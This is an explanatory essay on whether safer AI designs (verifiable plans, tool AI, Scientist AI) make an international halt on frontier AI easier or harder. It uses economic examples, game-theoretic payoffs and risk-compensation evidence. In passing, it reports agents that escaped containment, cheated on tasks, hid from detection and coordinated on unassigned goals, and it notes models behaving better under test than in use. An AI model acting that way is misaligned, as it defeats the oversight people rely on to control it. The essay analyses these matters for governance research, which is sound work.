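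Suppose an AI controls the gates of a dam. It uses rainfall forecasts and water levels to produce a plan for opening the gates, along with a proof that the water will stay below the top of the dam. A verifier then checks the proof. If it rejects the proof, the gates follow a simple backup rule. Nobody has to trust the AI or understand how it found the plan, because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one.

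However, the proof holds only if the world model is accurate. If the model assumes that no storm will bring more than 300 millimetres of rain, the proof does not cover a storm that brings 400. Engineers can model a dam fairly well, but nobody can reliably model how a million people will react to a persuasive message. The approach therefore suits bounded engineering tasks much better than general assistants.

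LawZero's newer result sets an upper bound on the probability that training will produce a dangerous Predictor, so its guarantee applies to the training process rather than to each action. Tegmark wants regulators to demand such figures before they approve any system that is more general. He points out that a jet engine must have a failure rate below 0.0001% per hour. Developers have no accepted way to calculate such a number for a frontier model.

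### Two properties out of three

Anthony Aguirre, also of the Future of Life Institute, proposes a simpler rule in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Developers could build systems that are highly autonomous, general or intelligent, or perhaps two of these, but not all three. The blogger natezsharpe gives examples of what this would allow in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, is intelligent but neither general nor autonomous. A self-driving car, which turns camera images into steering commands, is intelligent and autonomous but can only drive. A chatbot can discuss almost anything but is not autonomous, because it responds only when a person prompts it.

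Each of these systems lacks something it would need to escape human control. The car cannot plan a cyberattack, and the chatbot does not start one by itself. But all three properties come in degrees, so a regulator would have to decide how much of each to allow. Developers can also add a missing property later, and autonomy is probably the easiest to add.

### A rival removes the approval step

Gwern argues that people will replace AI tools with agents mainly because they want tasks done, and advice is only a substitute for that. An agent also does not have to wait for a person to act, and this advantage grows as AI gets faster.

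Suppose a firm sells wholesalers an AI adviser that recommends which goods to order. The AI takes one minute per order, and the order then waits nine minutes for an employee to approve it. If engineers make the AI twice as fast, the total falls only from 10 minutes to nine and a half. A rival sells the same AI without the approval step, so the same improvement cuts its time from one minute to half a minute. This increases the rival's speed advantage from 10 times as fast to 19 times as fast.

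The approval step also costs money. Say the AI costs $0.50 per order and the employee's time costs $2. The AI makes a mistake in one order in 100, each mistake costs the wholesaler $50, and the employee catches half of the mistakes.

| Average cost per order | Adviser with approval | Agent without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Running the AI | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Employee's time | $2.00 | none |
| Mistakes | $0.25 | $0.50 |
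| Total | $2.75 | $1.00 |

The wholesalers switch to the rival even though it makes twice as many costly mistakes, and the first firm has to drop the approval step or lose its market. The performance penalty so far is nine minutes of delay and $1.75 in added expense, but the adviser may also be less capable. The rival's agent can place small orders with hundreds of new suppliers, see which ones deliver on time and adjust its next orders. The adviser could do the same only if an employee approved every trial.

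Other designs have different penalties. A Scientist AI with its guardrail is more expensive to run because it needs at least three estimates to answer one question, and it is less capable because it sometimes refuses to answer. A system that must prove its plans safe cannot use a good plan that it cannot prove is safe.

Gwern gives real cases of people becoming the bottleneck. In high-frequency trading, if a person accounts for half the time a decision takes, speeding up everything else can at most double the overall speed. In chess games between mixed teams of people and computers, the people at first chose most of the moves themselves and later chose among the computer's suggestions. From about 2007, they increasingly lost games through their own errors, including clicking on the wrong square. People who rarely intervene also lose the skill to do it well. If the employee in the example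 eventually caught only one mistake in 10, the firm would still pay $2 for the approval step but would get little safety from it.

### Whether agents also learn better

Gwern also argues, more originally, that agents will be more intelligent because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a system has to find a material's melting point, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within about one degree. If it learns from measurements at random temperatures, it needs on the order of 1,000 of them. If it can choose the temperatures, it can test 500 degrees first, then 250 or 750 depending on the result, and keep halving the range. Ten measurements are enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

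AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, is a more realistic example. It first learned to predict the moves in a fixed collection of human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman only after it played against itself and learned from positions that had never appeared in human games.

Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent can never be worse than the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when acting is unhelpful. It also does not address safety, since an agent that can limit itself to answering questions may not do so.

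The argument about learning is weaker than it looks, because Gwern counts even a network's choices of which part of an image to examine and how long to work on a problem as "actions". These choices may make a system more intelligent, but they do not give it access to, say, a bank account, and a tool AI could make them too. The system in the melting-point example could recommend each temperature and let a person do the measurement. Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that a Scientist AI could design experiments without being an agent.

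Some skills are harder to learn this way. A system that negotiates contracts or runs a business has to learn how others respond to it, and it learns slowly if a person must carry out every step. The loss of capability is therefore likely to be greatest for the tasks where a badly behaved agent could do the most damage.

### What the spread of agents shows

The economic half of Gwern's essay, first published in 2016, has held up well. By October 2024, as Tegmark noted, developers had already connected the most capable models to memory, databases and software that runs code. In 2025, natezsharpe still listed Claude and GPT-4 as general and intelligent but not as systems that plan and act for themselves. Since then, METR has estimated that a Claude model succeeds about half the time at tasks that take human experts at least 16 hours. The Claude product line, which supplied one of the main examples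 of a system that kept to Aguirre's rule, now arguably breaks it. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies a book against building superintelligence, attributes the shift to business incentives and user demand for agentic AI.

The evidence on whether agents are more intelligent than tools is mixed. Frontier models still get much of their knowledge from pretraining on a fixed body of text, which is how a tool would learn. But reinforcement learning and extra computation on harder problems have made them better at programming and reasoning, much as Gwern expected. No public experiment has compared two frontier models that used the same amount of compute, one trained to act and the other only to predict. AlphaGo comes close to such a comparison, but Go has fixed rules, a clear winner, and no risk to anyone when a program plays millions of games. How much less capable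 a tool would be than an agent in fields without these features is unknown.

Autonomy has also turned out to be dangerous. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) describes agents that escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated towards goals nobody had given them, including cyberattacks. Companies have kept selling agents regardless. This is less surprising when the harm falls on others, as it did when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, which had not chosen to run them.

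### Turning a tool into an agent

Anyone who can send questions to a capable tool can try to turn it into an agent. The usual method is to write a short program that runs in a loop:

1. The program gives the model a goal and a record of what has happened so far, and asks for the next step.
2. It carries out the step with a tool, such as a web browser or a payment system.
3. It adds the result to the record, which serves as the model's memory.
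4. It returns to the first step until the model reports that it has reached the goal.

The model itself does not change. It still takes in text and puts out text, but nobody approves the steps any more.

Such a loop works badly with a weak model because errors accumulate. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and one failure ruins the task, a 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, the task succeeds about 90% of the time. Developers who make a tool more accurate therefore also make it easier to turn into a useful agent, whether or not they intend to.

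Even a pure predictor can become part of an agent. A program could list 1,000 possible actions, ask the predictor for the probability that each would double a company's profits, and carry out the one with the highest score. LawZero would allow agency in the code around the Predictor, where people can audit it and see its goal. This is an advantage over a model with hidden goals, but a visible goal can still be a bad one, and someone with a copy of the whole system could delete the guardrail.

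A tool AI might even recommend that it be turned into an agent. In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of the 2013 racing model, imagines asking a tool AI for the best plan to achieve some goal. A good plan uses everything the owner has, including the AI itself, so the best plan may be to let the AI act. The AI could suggest this without any wish for freedom, just by answering the question correctly.

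A rule that permits tools and forbids agents would therefore have to cover the code around a model as well as the model. A company that runs a tool on its own computers can look for customers who seem to be using it in a loop and cut them off, though it will miss some. It loses this control once people can download the weights. A compute threshold does not help much either, because writing the loop requires no training. Checking whether developers follow such a rule is also hard.

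### When the safer product can win

Drexler argues that competition will not always push people out of decisions. He accepts that AI will take over tactical choices where speed is critical, such as making financial trades or launching defensive missiles. But strategic decisions have higher stakes and usually allow more time. An AI that can make an excellent decision can also offer a person several excellent options, and the person loses little by taking an hour to choose.

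In the wholesale example, the approval step costs $2 and catches a mistake in one order out of 200, so it is worth paying for if a mistake costs more than $400. That rules it out for a $50 ordering error but easily justifies it for a wrong dose of a dangerous drug. Reliability can therefore be worth more than autonomy in medicine or aviation, even without regulation. But if the AI improves to one mistake in 1,000 orders and the employee still catches half the mistakes, a mistake must cost more than $4,000 to justify approval. As AI improves, approval stops making commercial sense in one field after another, starting with those where mistakes cost the least.

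Liability can make the adviser cheaper than the agent. Suppose each mistake costs the wholesaler $50 but also does $950 of damage to other people, for instance because the goods are unsafe. A wholesaler who does not have to pay for that damage still prefers the agent, which costs $1.00 per order against $2.75 for the adviser. If the law makes the wholesaler pay, the agent costs $10.50 per order and the adviser $7.50. Aguirre proposes strict liability, which applies even if the developer was not negligent, for systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents, although the pressure to adopt them would remain.

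Liability works less well for the worst outcomes. A company cannot pay for more damage than it is worth, so any damage beyond that costs it nothing, and no court could compensate anyone after human extinction. In 2012, a software failure cost Knight Capital, an American trading firm, more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. The loss nearly destroyed the firm and gave others a strong reason to be careful, but Knight bore most of it itself.

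Some safety work also makes a product better. Drexler points out that a design system has to find out what its client wants, so human oversight is part of the service and not just a delay. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., OpenAI, 2022) provides experimental evidence, using a method that safety researchers had helped develop. People preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-weight model to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights. The training initially made the models worse at some standard tests, but the researchers greatly reduced this loss by mixing in some of the original pretraining.

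That kind of safety work improved performance overall, and customers could see the improvement every time they used the model. But customers cannot tell whether a system would try to escape human control in some rare situation, so a developer who spends money to prevent that may have nothing extra to sell.

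## How safer designs can make an agreement easier

A safer design that loses customers to a more powerful rival may still help bring about a halt, because a halt would take the rival off the market. The parties could then use the safer design to get some of what they want from AI while holding back the dangerous systems.

### What parties could keep

People would give up less during a halt if safer AI still brought them new medicines and economic growth. The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults about AI that matches human experts. Of these, 83% considered curing diseases a good reason to develop it, 75% wider access to education and healthcare, and 70% faster economic growth. Safer designs could plausibly provide some of each. Sixty percent considered competing with other countries a good reason, and a halt would satisfy them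 only if it also bound those countries.

Tegmark expects tool AI to help with medical research, cleaner energy and personal tutoring. In 2024 he argued that it would be worth waiting another couple of decades for anything more general. His argument was easier to accept before general agents became good at long programming tasks.

The benefits also depend on which systems an agreement prohibits. In the comments on *The Hopium Wars*, a reader asked how Tegmark's demand for numerical safety guarantees would apply to o1, then OpenAI's newest reasoning model. A rule strict enough to exclude o1 would let people keep AlphaFold but not their coding assistants. A looser rule would preserve more of the benefits but also more of the danger.

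In the two-player example, where a lone racer runs a 20% chance of disaster, racing alone is worth 0.8 and a joint halt only 0.6. If safe systems raised the value of a joint halt to 0.85, a player who expected the other to halt would do better by halting too, so the prisoner's dilemma would become an assurance game. Players would still need a lot of confidence in each other, because halting would be the better choice only for a player who thought the other was more than about 79% likely to halt.

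Safe systems also help players who already fear a disaster. If the chance of disaster is 50% with one racer and 60% with two, the players are in an assurance game from the start. Raising the value of a joint halt to 0.85 means each player needs to be only about 22% confident that the other will halt, instead of 50%.

### Access for those who comply

These figures are for the case where a player who breaks the halt loses the safe systems. Suppose instead that safe systems add 0.25 to the prize of anyone who has them, unless a disaster happens. A lone racer who keeps them gets 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, which is more than the 0.85 from a joint halt.

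| Outcome for a player | Safe systems only while both halt | Safe systems for everyone | Safe systems only for players who halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races alone | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Both halt | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Both race | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Left behind | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

If everyone has the safe systems, both players are better off than before, but they are back in a prisoner's dilemma. The systems might add less to a lone racer's prize than the 0.25 they add during a halt, since the racer's more powerful AI could do many of the same jobs. But a joint halt remains better for each player than racing alone only if the systems add less than about 0.06 to that prize.

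The argument for giving the safe systems only to players who comply by halting is that halting is then the better choice whatever the other player does. The margin is tiny if the other player races (0.36 for halting against 0.35 for racing).

Withholding the systems would be difficult, especially once people had downloaded the weights. The countries most able to race are also the most able to build their own safe systems, so conditional access would put more pressure on smaller states, and on companies that need a licence, than on the United States or China. It could also deprive patients of medicines because their government cheated. If the parties exempted medicine, they would give up part of their leverage.

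### Work for companies and researchers

Companies and their staff would have less reason to fight a halt if it left them profitable work. A company with 100,000 chips could use them to run medical and engineering tools instead of training a larger model. Tegmark adds that a ban on uncontrollable systems would encourage companies to work on control, because the first to solve the problem could sell a product that nobody else was allowed to release. Drug companies pay for trials for much the same reason.

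Allowing safer designs will reduce companies' opposition to a halt only if those designs replace much of the profit that the companies expected from the forbidden systems. Suppose a leading developer expects to earn $100 billion from its next general agent and could earn $30 billion from tools instead. It would still lose $70 billion under a halt and would probably lobby against it. A smaller firm that makes only tools would gain, because the halt would remove a stronger competitor. Safer designs could therefore divide the industry even if the leading developers remained opposed. Some chemical companies similarly had substitutes to sell when governments restricted ozone-destroying chemicals.

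### Protection against outsiders

A state that joins a halt may worry that criminals or a state that stayed out will attack it with AI. Safer systems could reduce this fear by finding and fixing weaknesses in the joining state's software. One reader of *The Hopium Wars* expected AI to become extremely reliable at mathematics and programming before it mastered most other work. Such a system could write software and prove that the software does only what its specification allows, which would eliminate many of the flaws that hackers exploit.

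The proof would not cover faulty hardware or a break-in at the server room. It would also be of little use against a pathogen, because nobody can list every way a virus might harm a person. Another reader, who had worked on tests of biological risk from AI, thought that much smaller models than the leading ones might soon be dangerous in this field. A halt on frontier training would not stop people from using these smaller models, so states would need other defences anyway.

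Defenders also need to get the tools before attackers do, because a program that finds flaws to repair can also find flaws to exploit. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only a vetted group of defenders access to Claude Mythos, a model that can find and exploit flaws in widely used software, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Mythos is a frontier model, not a safer design, but parties to a halt could share defensive tools in a similar way.

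Better defences might also make states less afraid of coming second. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, when the loser gives up nothing, to 1, when the winner takes everything. Suppose two states are level and fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence (an uncertainty of 0.1 in the model). According to the paper's formula, each will pause alongside the other if losing control seems at least 2.6*W* − 1 times as bad as winning safely seems good. That threshold falls from 1.6 when *W* is 1 to about 0.8 when *W* is 0.7. The model does not include safer designs, but a state that could protect its power grid and nuclear forces would plausibly face a lower *W*.

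### Help for inspectors and negotiators

A country could use an AI system to check a rival's data centres without learning the rival's secrets. Suppose two countries agree on a compute limit for training runs and jointly examine a narrow AI system that reads training records. Each installs a copy in the other's data centres. The system reports only whether a training run exceeded the limit, so neither country learns anything about the other's algorithms. Each would need to be confident that the other had not altered the system or given it false records. The system also could not detect chips in undeclared buildings.

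A reader of *The Hopium Wars* suggested a more flexible version, in which countries choose which dangers to monitor. A country that agreed to monitoring for biological weapons, for example, would share its reports on that danger and see those of every other participant, without having to open up anything else. This would make the agreement easy to join, but a country could leave out the danger that worried its rivals most.

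Negotiators might use a question-answering system to estimate how quickly a cheater could train a dangerous model under each draft of the limits. If both sides ran the same system and could check its calculations, they might at least agree on the estimates. These uses are still only ideas.

Safer AI could also be a good subject for a first agreement. *Artificial General Intelligence*, a white paper by Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues based on a 2018 meeting of AI safety groups, recommends early cooperation on concrete issues with lower stakes, to create precedents and infrastructure for later. For instance, two countries could first test medical AI together, then use the same laboratories and contacts when negotiating over something more dangerous. The white paper also raises the possibility of turning a race in capabilities into one in security, predictability and control.

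### Limited AI while stronger systems wait

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, compared five routes to a good outcome in *AI Safety "Success Stories"* (2019). In the one called the "interim quality-of-life improver", world powers hold back stronger AI while researchers work out how to make it safe. Meanwhile, people use limited AIs to cure diseases and solve other urgent problems. Wei Dai thought using limited AIs this way might be politically wise as well as morally right.

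The other routes involve different kinds of AI. A "sovereign singleton" takes over the world and runs it according to human values. A "pivotal tool" performs one decisive task, such as disabling every dangerous AI project, and then waits for instructions. A "corrigible contender" follows its users' wishes and competes with other AIs on their behalf. A "research assistant" helps a leading project extend its lead, which prepares the way for one of the other routes.

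| Route | Difficulty of making the AI safe | Lead needed over other AIs | Can accept a performance penalty | Needs strong global coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign singleton | Very high | High | Yes | No |
| Pivotal tool | Medium | High | Yes | No |
| Corrigible contender | High | None | No | No |
| Interim quality-of-life improver | Low | None | Yes | Yes |
| Research assistant | Low | Low | To some extent | No |

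These ratings are Wei Dai's judgements, and other researchers disputed parts of the comparison. In his ratings, the interim route is the only one that needs strong global coordination, but it requires no lead over other AIs and relatively little progress on safety. It can also be combined with research assistants, which could work on the unsolved safety problems during the halt.

Rohin Shah, the safety researcher whom Wei Dai credits with the idea, was less sure that the coordination had to be strong. He could imagine limited AIs that were just as competitive as the alternatives, so few people would want anything else. Their disagreement is mainly about the size of the performance penalty. A weak agreement might be enough if the penalty is small. If it is large, safer designs still make a halt more bearable, but somebody has to enforce it.

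### Whether states would stop in their own interest

Tegmark thinks the United States and China could each stop building uncontrollable AI without first making a deal. Neither government wants to lose power to a machine, so each has a reason to forbid its own companies to build such AI. He compares this to safety rules for drugs and aircraft. Countries adopted those to protect their own people, and their regulators later harmonised them, partly to make exporting easier.

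Under his plan, the two countries would keep competing over tool AI, including military tools, and each would remain too well armed for the other to attack. Once both had banned uncontrollable systems at home, they would both want to press the rest of the world to do the same, because otherwise a company could move to a country with weak rules.

In the two-player example, this claim means that a player should halt even if the other races. With the original prizes and a 20% chance of disaster from a lone racer, halting is better only if a second racer would raise that chance above 68%. If everyone has safe systems worth 0.25, a player who is left behind loses less, and the threshold falls to 52%. Tool AI therefore strengthens Tegmark's case, but a government would still have to believe that joining the race would more than double the chance of disaster.

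Several readers doubted that governments would see it this way. One said some leaders would risk losing control rather than let a rival win. A government could also impose strict standards on consumer products while its military secretly built something stronger. Another reader warned that frightening officials could make things worse. If officials believe scientists can contain a dangerous AI in a laboratory, they may want one to study before a rival gets it, and they will spend more the more dangerous it sounds.

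Tegmark replied that one proposed method of control came with no proofs, or even a numerical limit on the risk. He thinks building such a system without a convincing plan would be crazy, even for someone who feared permanent dictatorship far more than extinction, because both countries could instead keep improving their tools and deterring each other. He thinks leaders have not understood this because of a well-funded disinformation campaign, which he likens to the tobacco industry's.

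This is a good answer only to a government that admits it has no way to keep control. A government that trusts its own scientists to find a way would need strong evidence that they were wrong, and would probably also want proof that its rival's military had stopped. Such proof requires inspections, so the international cooperation that Tegmark expects to come later might have to come first.

### What the public would accept

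A government would find it easier to join a halt that its voters supported. No survey or experiment seems to have tested whether people are more willing to support a ban that exempts tool AI. Researchers could test this by describing a ban to all respondents and telling a randomly chosen half that safe tools would remain legal. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measured support for bans on smarter-than-human AI, the data centres that could train it, and sentient AI, but its questions on bans did not mention a safe alternative.

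The closest evidence comes from a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely American voters (AI Policy Institute, *AI Toplines*, 2026). It described a temporary ban on building systems more powerful than existing ones until research proved them safe, with today's AI staying legal. Voters preferred this ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. Responses about data centres in their area were similar, with 57% choosing a ban over a data centre with no AI rules, but only 38% choosing a ban over one with safety rules.

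Safer AI can therefore draw support away from a ban when people have to choose between the two. The poll did not measure support for a proposal that combines them. The standards that voters preferred were also very demanding, because they required companies to prevent their models from evading human control. If developers cannot do that for their most advanced systems, the standards would in effect ban those systems.

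People seem to distinguish between superintelligence and AI in general. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026) reports a February 2026 poll in which 69% of likely voters agreed with the 2025 statement's conditional prohibition on superintelligence and 9% disagreed. The Institute campaigns for that prohibition. In a June 2026 survey reported in Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI*, only 17.7% of adults picked a ban on all use of AI from a list of policies. The two figures are not directly comparable, because people agree with a statement more readily than they pick it from a list.

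People who support AI safety may not support a treaty. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) showed pairs of hypothetical regulations to 14,239 people in seven countries. Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose proposals that put safety first than those that put innovation first, although the difference in China was not statistically significant. Respondents in most of the countries favoured international rules over national ones, but Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. These results fit Tegmark's plan to begin with national bans better than a plan that begins with a treaty.

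Americans may also want things that are hard to combine. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) describes a survey by the nonprofit Fathom in which they wanted guardrails on AI but also wanted their country to stay dominant in it. Tegmark's plan would let the United States compete for dominance in tool AI. Pollsters also do not seem to have asked whether voters would settle for that.

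## How safer designs can make an agreement harder

Safer designs can also work against a halt, because people who feel protected tend to take more risks, which economists call risk compensation. A developer with a safer method may build a more powerful system than it would have dared to before. Suppose the method cuts the danger per unit of capability by 30%, and developers respond by building 60% more capability. The total risk then rises by 12%, since 0.7 × 1.6 = 1.12. Any increase in capability above about 43% would outweigh the safety benefit, since 1 ÷ 0.7 is about 1.43.

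### How far a single developer would go

A developer may offset safety work in this way even if it has no rivals. *Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a developer that chooses its AI's capability, *C*, after others have done an amount of safety work, *S*. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−*C*/*S*). A catastrophe is worth 0 to the developer, and survival is worth *C* + *k*, where *k* is the value of life without the AI.

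As capability increases, the reward rises at a proportional rate of 1/(*C* + *k*) and the chance of survival falls at a proportional rate of 1/*S*. The developer stops where these rates are equal, at *C* = *S* − *k*. The figures below use *k* = 1. The last two columns add a ceiling of 3, beyond which extra capability is worth nothing to the developer.

| Safety work | Capability, no ceiling | Chance of catastrophe | Capability, ceiling of 3 | Chance of catastrophe |
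|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 39% | 1 | 39% |
| 4 | 3 | 53% | 3 | 53% |
| 8 | 7 | 58% | 3 | 31% |
| 16 | 15 | 61% | 3 | 17% |

Doubling the safety work from 2 to 4 makes a catastrophe more likely. The developer is acting in its own interest, since its expected reward rises from 1.2 to 1.9, but people who would share the catastrophe and little of the reward might object. The result depends on *k*. A developer that considers life without AI as bad as a catastrophe runs a 63% risk no matter how much safety work others do, and one that considers life without AI worse than a catastrophe runs a smaller risk as safety improves.

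Aviation went through both stages. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, so there would be fewer crashes. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, passengers had little to gain from more reckless flying, so further safety work mostly just saved lives.

One reader of the post doubted that AI developers were holding back enough for this to matter. The reader argued that if developers are already building the most powerful systems they can, safety work can't make them less cautious and simply reduces the danger. The post's author agreed that developers were not showing much restraint at the time but thought there was a good chance they would show more later. Anthropic's decision to give only vetted defenders access to Claude Mythos suggests that there has been some restraint since then.

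### When competitors use up a safety breakthrough

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and colleagues added competition in a 2022 working paper, *Welfare Implications of Safety-Performance Tradeoffs in AI Safety Research*. Their model, which Modeling Cooperation describes in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, starts from a curve that shows the highest performance a company can reach at each level of safety. If it avoids a disaster, a company that accepts more risk gets a more capable system, which helps it beat its rivals. A safety breakthrough moves the whole curve, so the same performance carries less risk.

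Suppose, using invented numbers, that companies build systems with a performance of 10 and a 20% chance of disaster. A breakthrough cuts that chance to 10%. It also cuts the chance of disaster at a performance of 14 from 35% to 20%. Companies that accepted a 20% risk before may now build systems with a performance of 14, in which case the public is no safer.

They can't do this if they have reached a performance boundary, beyond which further gains are prohibitively expensive. If the boundary in the example is 12, companies stop there, and the safety improvement lowers the chance of disaster from 20% to 15%. Careless companies are likely to be at the boundary already, so safety improvements help most with them. Somewhat careful companies still have room to advance, so only a large improvement is sure to make their systems safer overall.

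The breakthrough can even raise total risk, but only if it makes systems safer at every level of performance and the model uses one particular formula for who wins the competition. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. Companies are more likely to offset part or all of the improvement. The model also leaves out the possibility that a breakthrough encourages researchers to push the boundary outwards, which would allow some offsetting even among careless companies.

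Stafford and two colleagues, all of whom also worked on the 2022 paper, reached a more pessimistic result. In their race model, modest safety improvements increased the overall danger across a wide range of assumptions. One likely reason is that states in the model choose between a few versions of a technology or none at all, so a small improvement can lead a state to deploy instead of waiting. A halt involves a similar choice between building a system and not building it.

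In the same model, the less hostile two states are, the larger a safety improvement has to be before it reliably reduces the danger. Bitter enemies will deploy their systems anyway, so making those systems safer reduces the danger. States friendly enough to negotiate may already be holding back, and a modest improvement could lead them to deploy. Stafford and colleagues give the example of fully autonomous weapons, which major militaries have avoided for fear of horrific mistakes. Partial progress might persuade governments that such weapons are safe enough while substantial risks remain. In their draft, Stafford and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share safety results until they have made large gains, or work on the less powerful version of a technology so that states choose it instead.

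Safety can also fall when developers spend more on it. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models a developer that divides its computing power between performance and safety, where higher performance may make each level of safety harder to reach. Suppose that performance and safety each grow with the square root of the computing power spent on them, but that each 1% rise in performance also lowers safety by about 1.5%. If the developer doubles its spending on both, performance rises by 41% and safety falls by 16%.

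### Losing the reason to stop

A safer design can make a halt unattractive to parties that would otherwise have kept it. In the two-player example, the chance of disaster is 50% if one player races and 60% if both do. A design that cuts these chances to 20% and 30% turns the assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma. Each player then gets 0.35 instead of the 0.6 they could have had if both had halted. But if both would have raced anyway, the design raises each player's payoff from 0.2 to 0.35.

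Even developers that do stop may stop later. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each permanently stop development. When the firms can see each other stop, neither continues past the point where the danger of continuing equals the gain in profit from continuing alone.

Suppose further development at first raises a firm's profits by 12% a year, and this rate drops by two percentage points with each year of progress. In a simple version of the model, firms that face a 10% annual risk of disaster stop after one year, with a total risk of about 10%. If a safer design lowers the annual risk to 6%, they continue for three years and the total risk rises to about 16%. With a much better design that has an annual risk of 1%, they continue for five and a half years, but the total risk falls to about 5%.

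These calculations assume that the design is as safe as the players think. If it only looks safer, the two players race expecting to get 0.35, but the chance of disaster is still 60% and they get 0.2. The false reassurance prevents the halt without making anyone safer. This is a realistic concern because models can behave better in tests than in use.

Governments might also accept safety measures in place of a limit on development. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety audits but doesn't limit the speed of development. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan modelled three competing companies in a scenario where development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. If every company had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance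 would fall to 53.6%. A common rule on how much computing power goes into making AI more capable would lower it to 4.1%. The 75% is an assumption, not a forecast, but the comparison suggests that safety spending would be a poor substitute for a limit on speed, though better than nothing if no limit was on offer.

### Evidence from roads and racetracks

The best-known evidence of risk compensation comes from cars. In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that drivers had largely compensated for safer cars by driving more dangerously. In the opening example, an offset that large would mean developers built close to 43% more capability. But *Notes on risk compensation* acknowledges that many later studies, including some follow-ups to Peltzman's, found little or no effect. Surf Wiki's *Risk compensation* likewise says the effect is usually small compared with the benefit of a safety measure,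 though occasionally large enough to outweigh it.

The evidence for a large effect is apparently strongest in NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series. Going slightly faster makes a racing driver much more likely to win, but it only gets an ordinary driver to their destination a minute or two earlier. AI developers seem more like racing drivers. There is also some evidence from workplaces. Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh (2023) warn that protective equipment on job sites can give workers a false sense of security and lead them to take more risks.

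Studies may miss part of the effect because people take time to notice that they are safer. Accidents fall as soon as cars improve, but drivers may speed up only after years of seeing fewer injuries, and governments may later raise speed limits. Similarly, AI safety work could look successful for a while before developers release the more powerful systems that this work makes acceptable.

However, in an AI race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, a higher maximum risk did not make participants more careful, so people may not speed up much when the risk is lower either. But the participants were not running companies, and nobody seems to have measured risk compensation among AI developers. The best guess from other fields is that it would cancel only part of a safety improvement, and a larger part in a close race.

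### What safety research adds to dangerous systems

Safety research can also make a dangerous system more capable, or at least more useful. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) recommends that researchers judge their work by how much it improves safety relative to general capability, and avoid advancing capability where they can. This is difficult because improvements in safety and capability are hard to tell apart.

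In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to separate them statistically. They combined the results of a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then checked whether models with higher scores also did better on safety tests. A correlation of 100% would mean that a safety test ranked the models in the same order as the capability score, and a negative correlation would mean that more capable models tended to be less safe.

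| Safety test | What a good score requires | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving helpful answers in conversation | 79% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text-based games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

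The average correlation between two tests of capability was 67.5%, so the first four safety tests measured little besides capability. A larger model could be better at both kinds of test, so these figures do not prove that safety research made the models more capable. But governments that relied on the first four tests might wrongly think the danger was falling each time a company built a more powerful model.

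Newer tests measure more of how models behave, and most of their results correlate only weakly with capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models will use dangerous tools, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between capability and safety, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a correlation between capability and misalignment scores of −0.45 for its first 21 models, but −0.16 after the researchers added 19 more. Models from different developers had different safety scores even when they were about equally capable.

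*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply human rights to people's lives, found a similar result within one company. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. More capable models are therefore not automatically safer, and parties to an agreement would do better to use tests like these.

Experiments on particular safety methods have found small effects on capability. *ReSI* (2026) tried a new kind of safety training on four models. Three models' scores on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning changed by between −0.9 and +2.3 percentage points, and the fourth's score fell further. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added text to a model's training data to give it better tendencies, and this had only a marginal effect on its general abilities. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment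 Failures* (2026), AI agents developed safety methods. The researchers checked that these preserved ability in mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions, but warn that the methods may have harmed abilities that were not measured.

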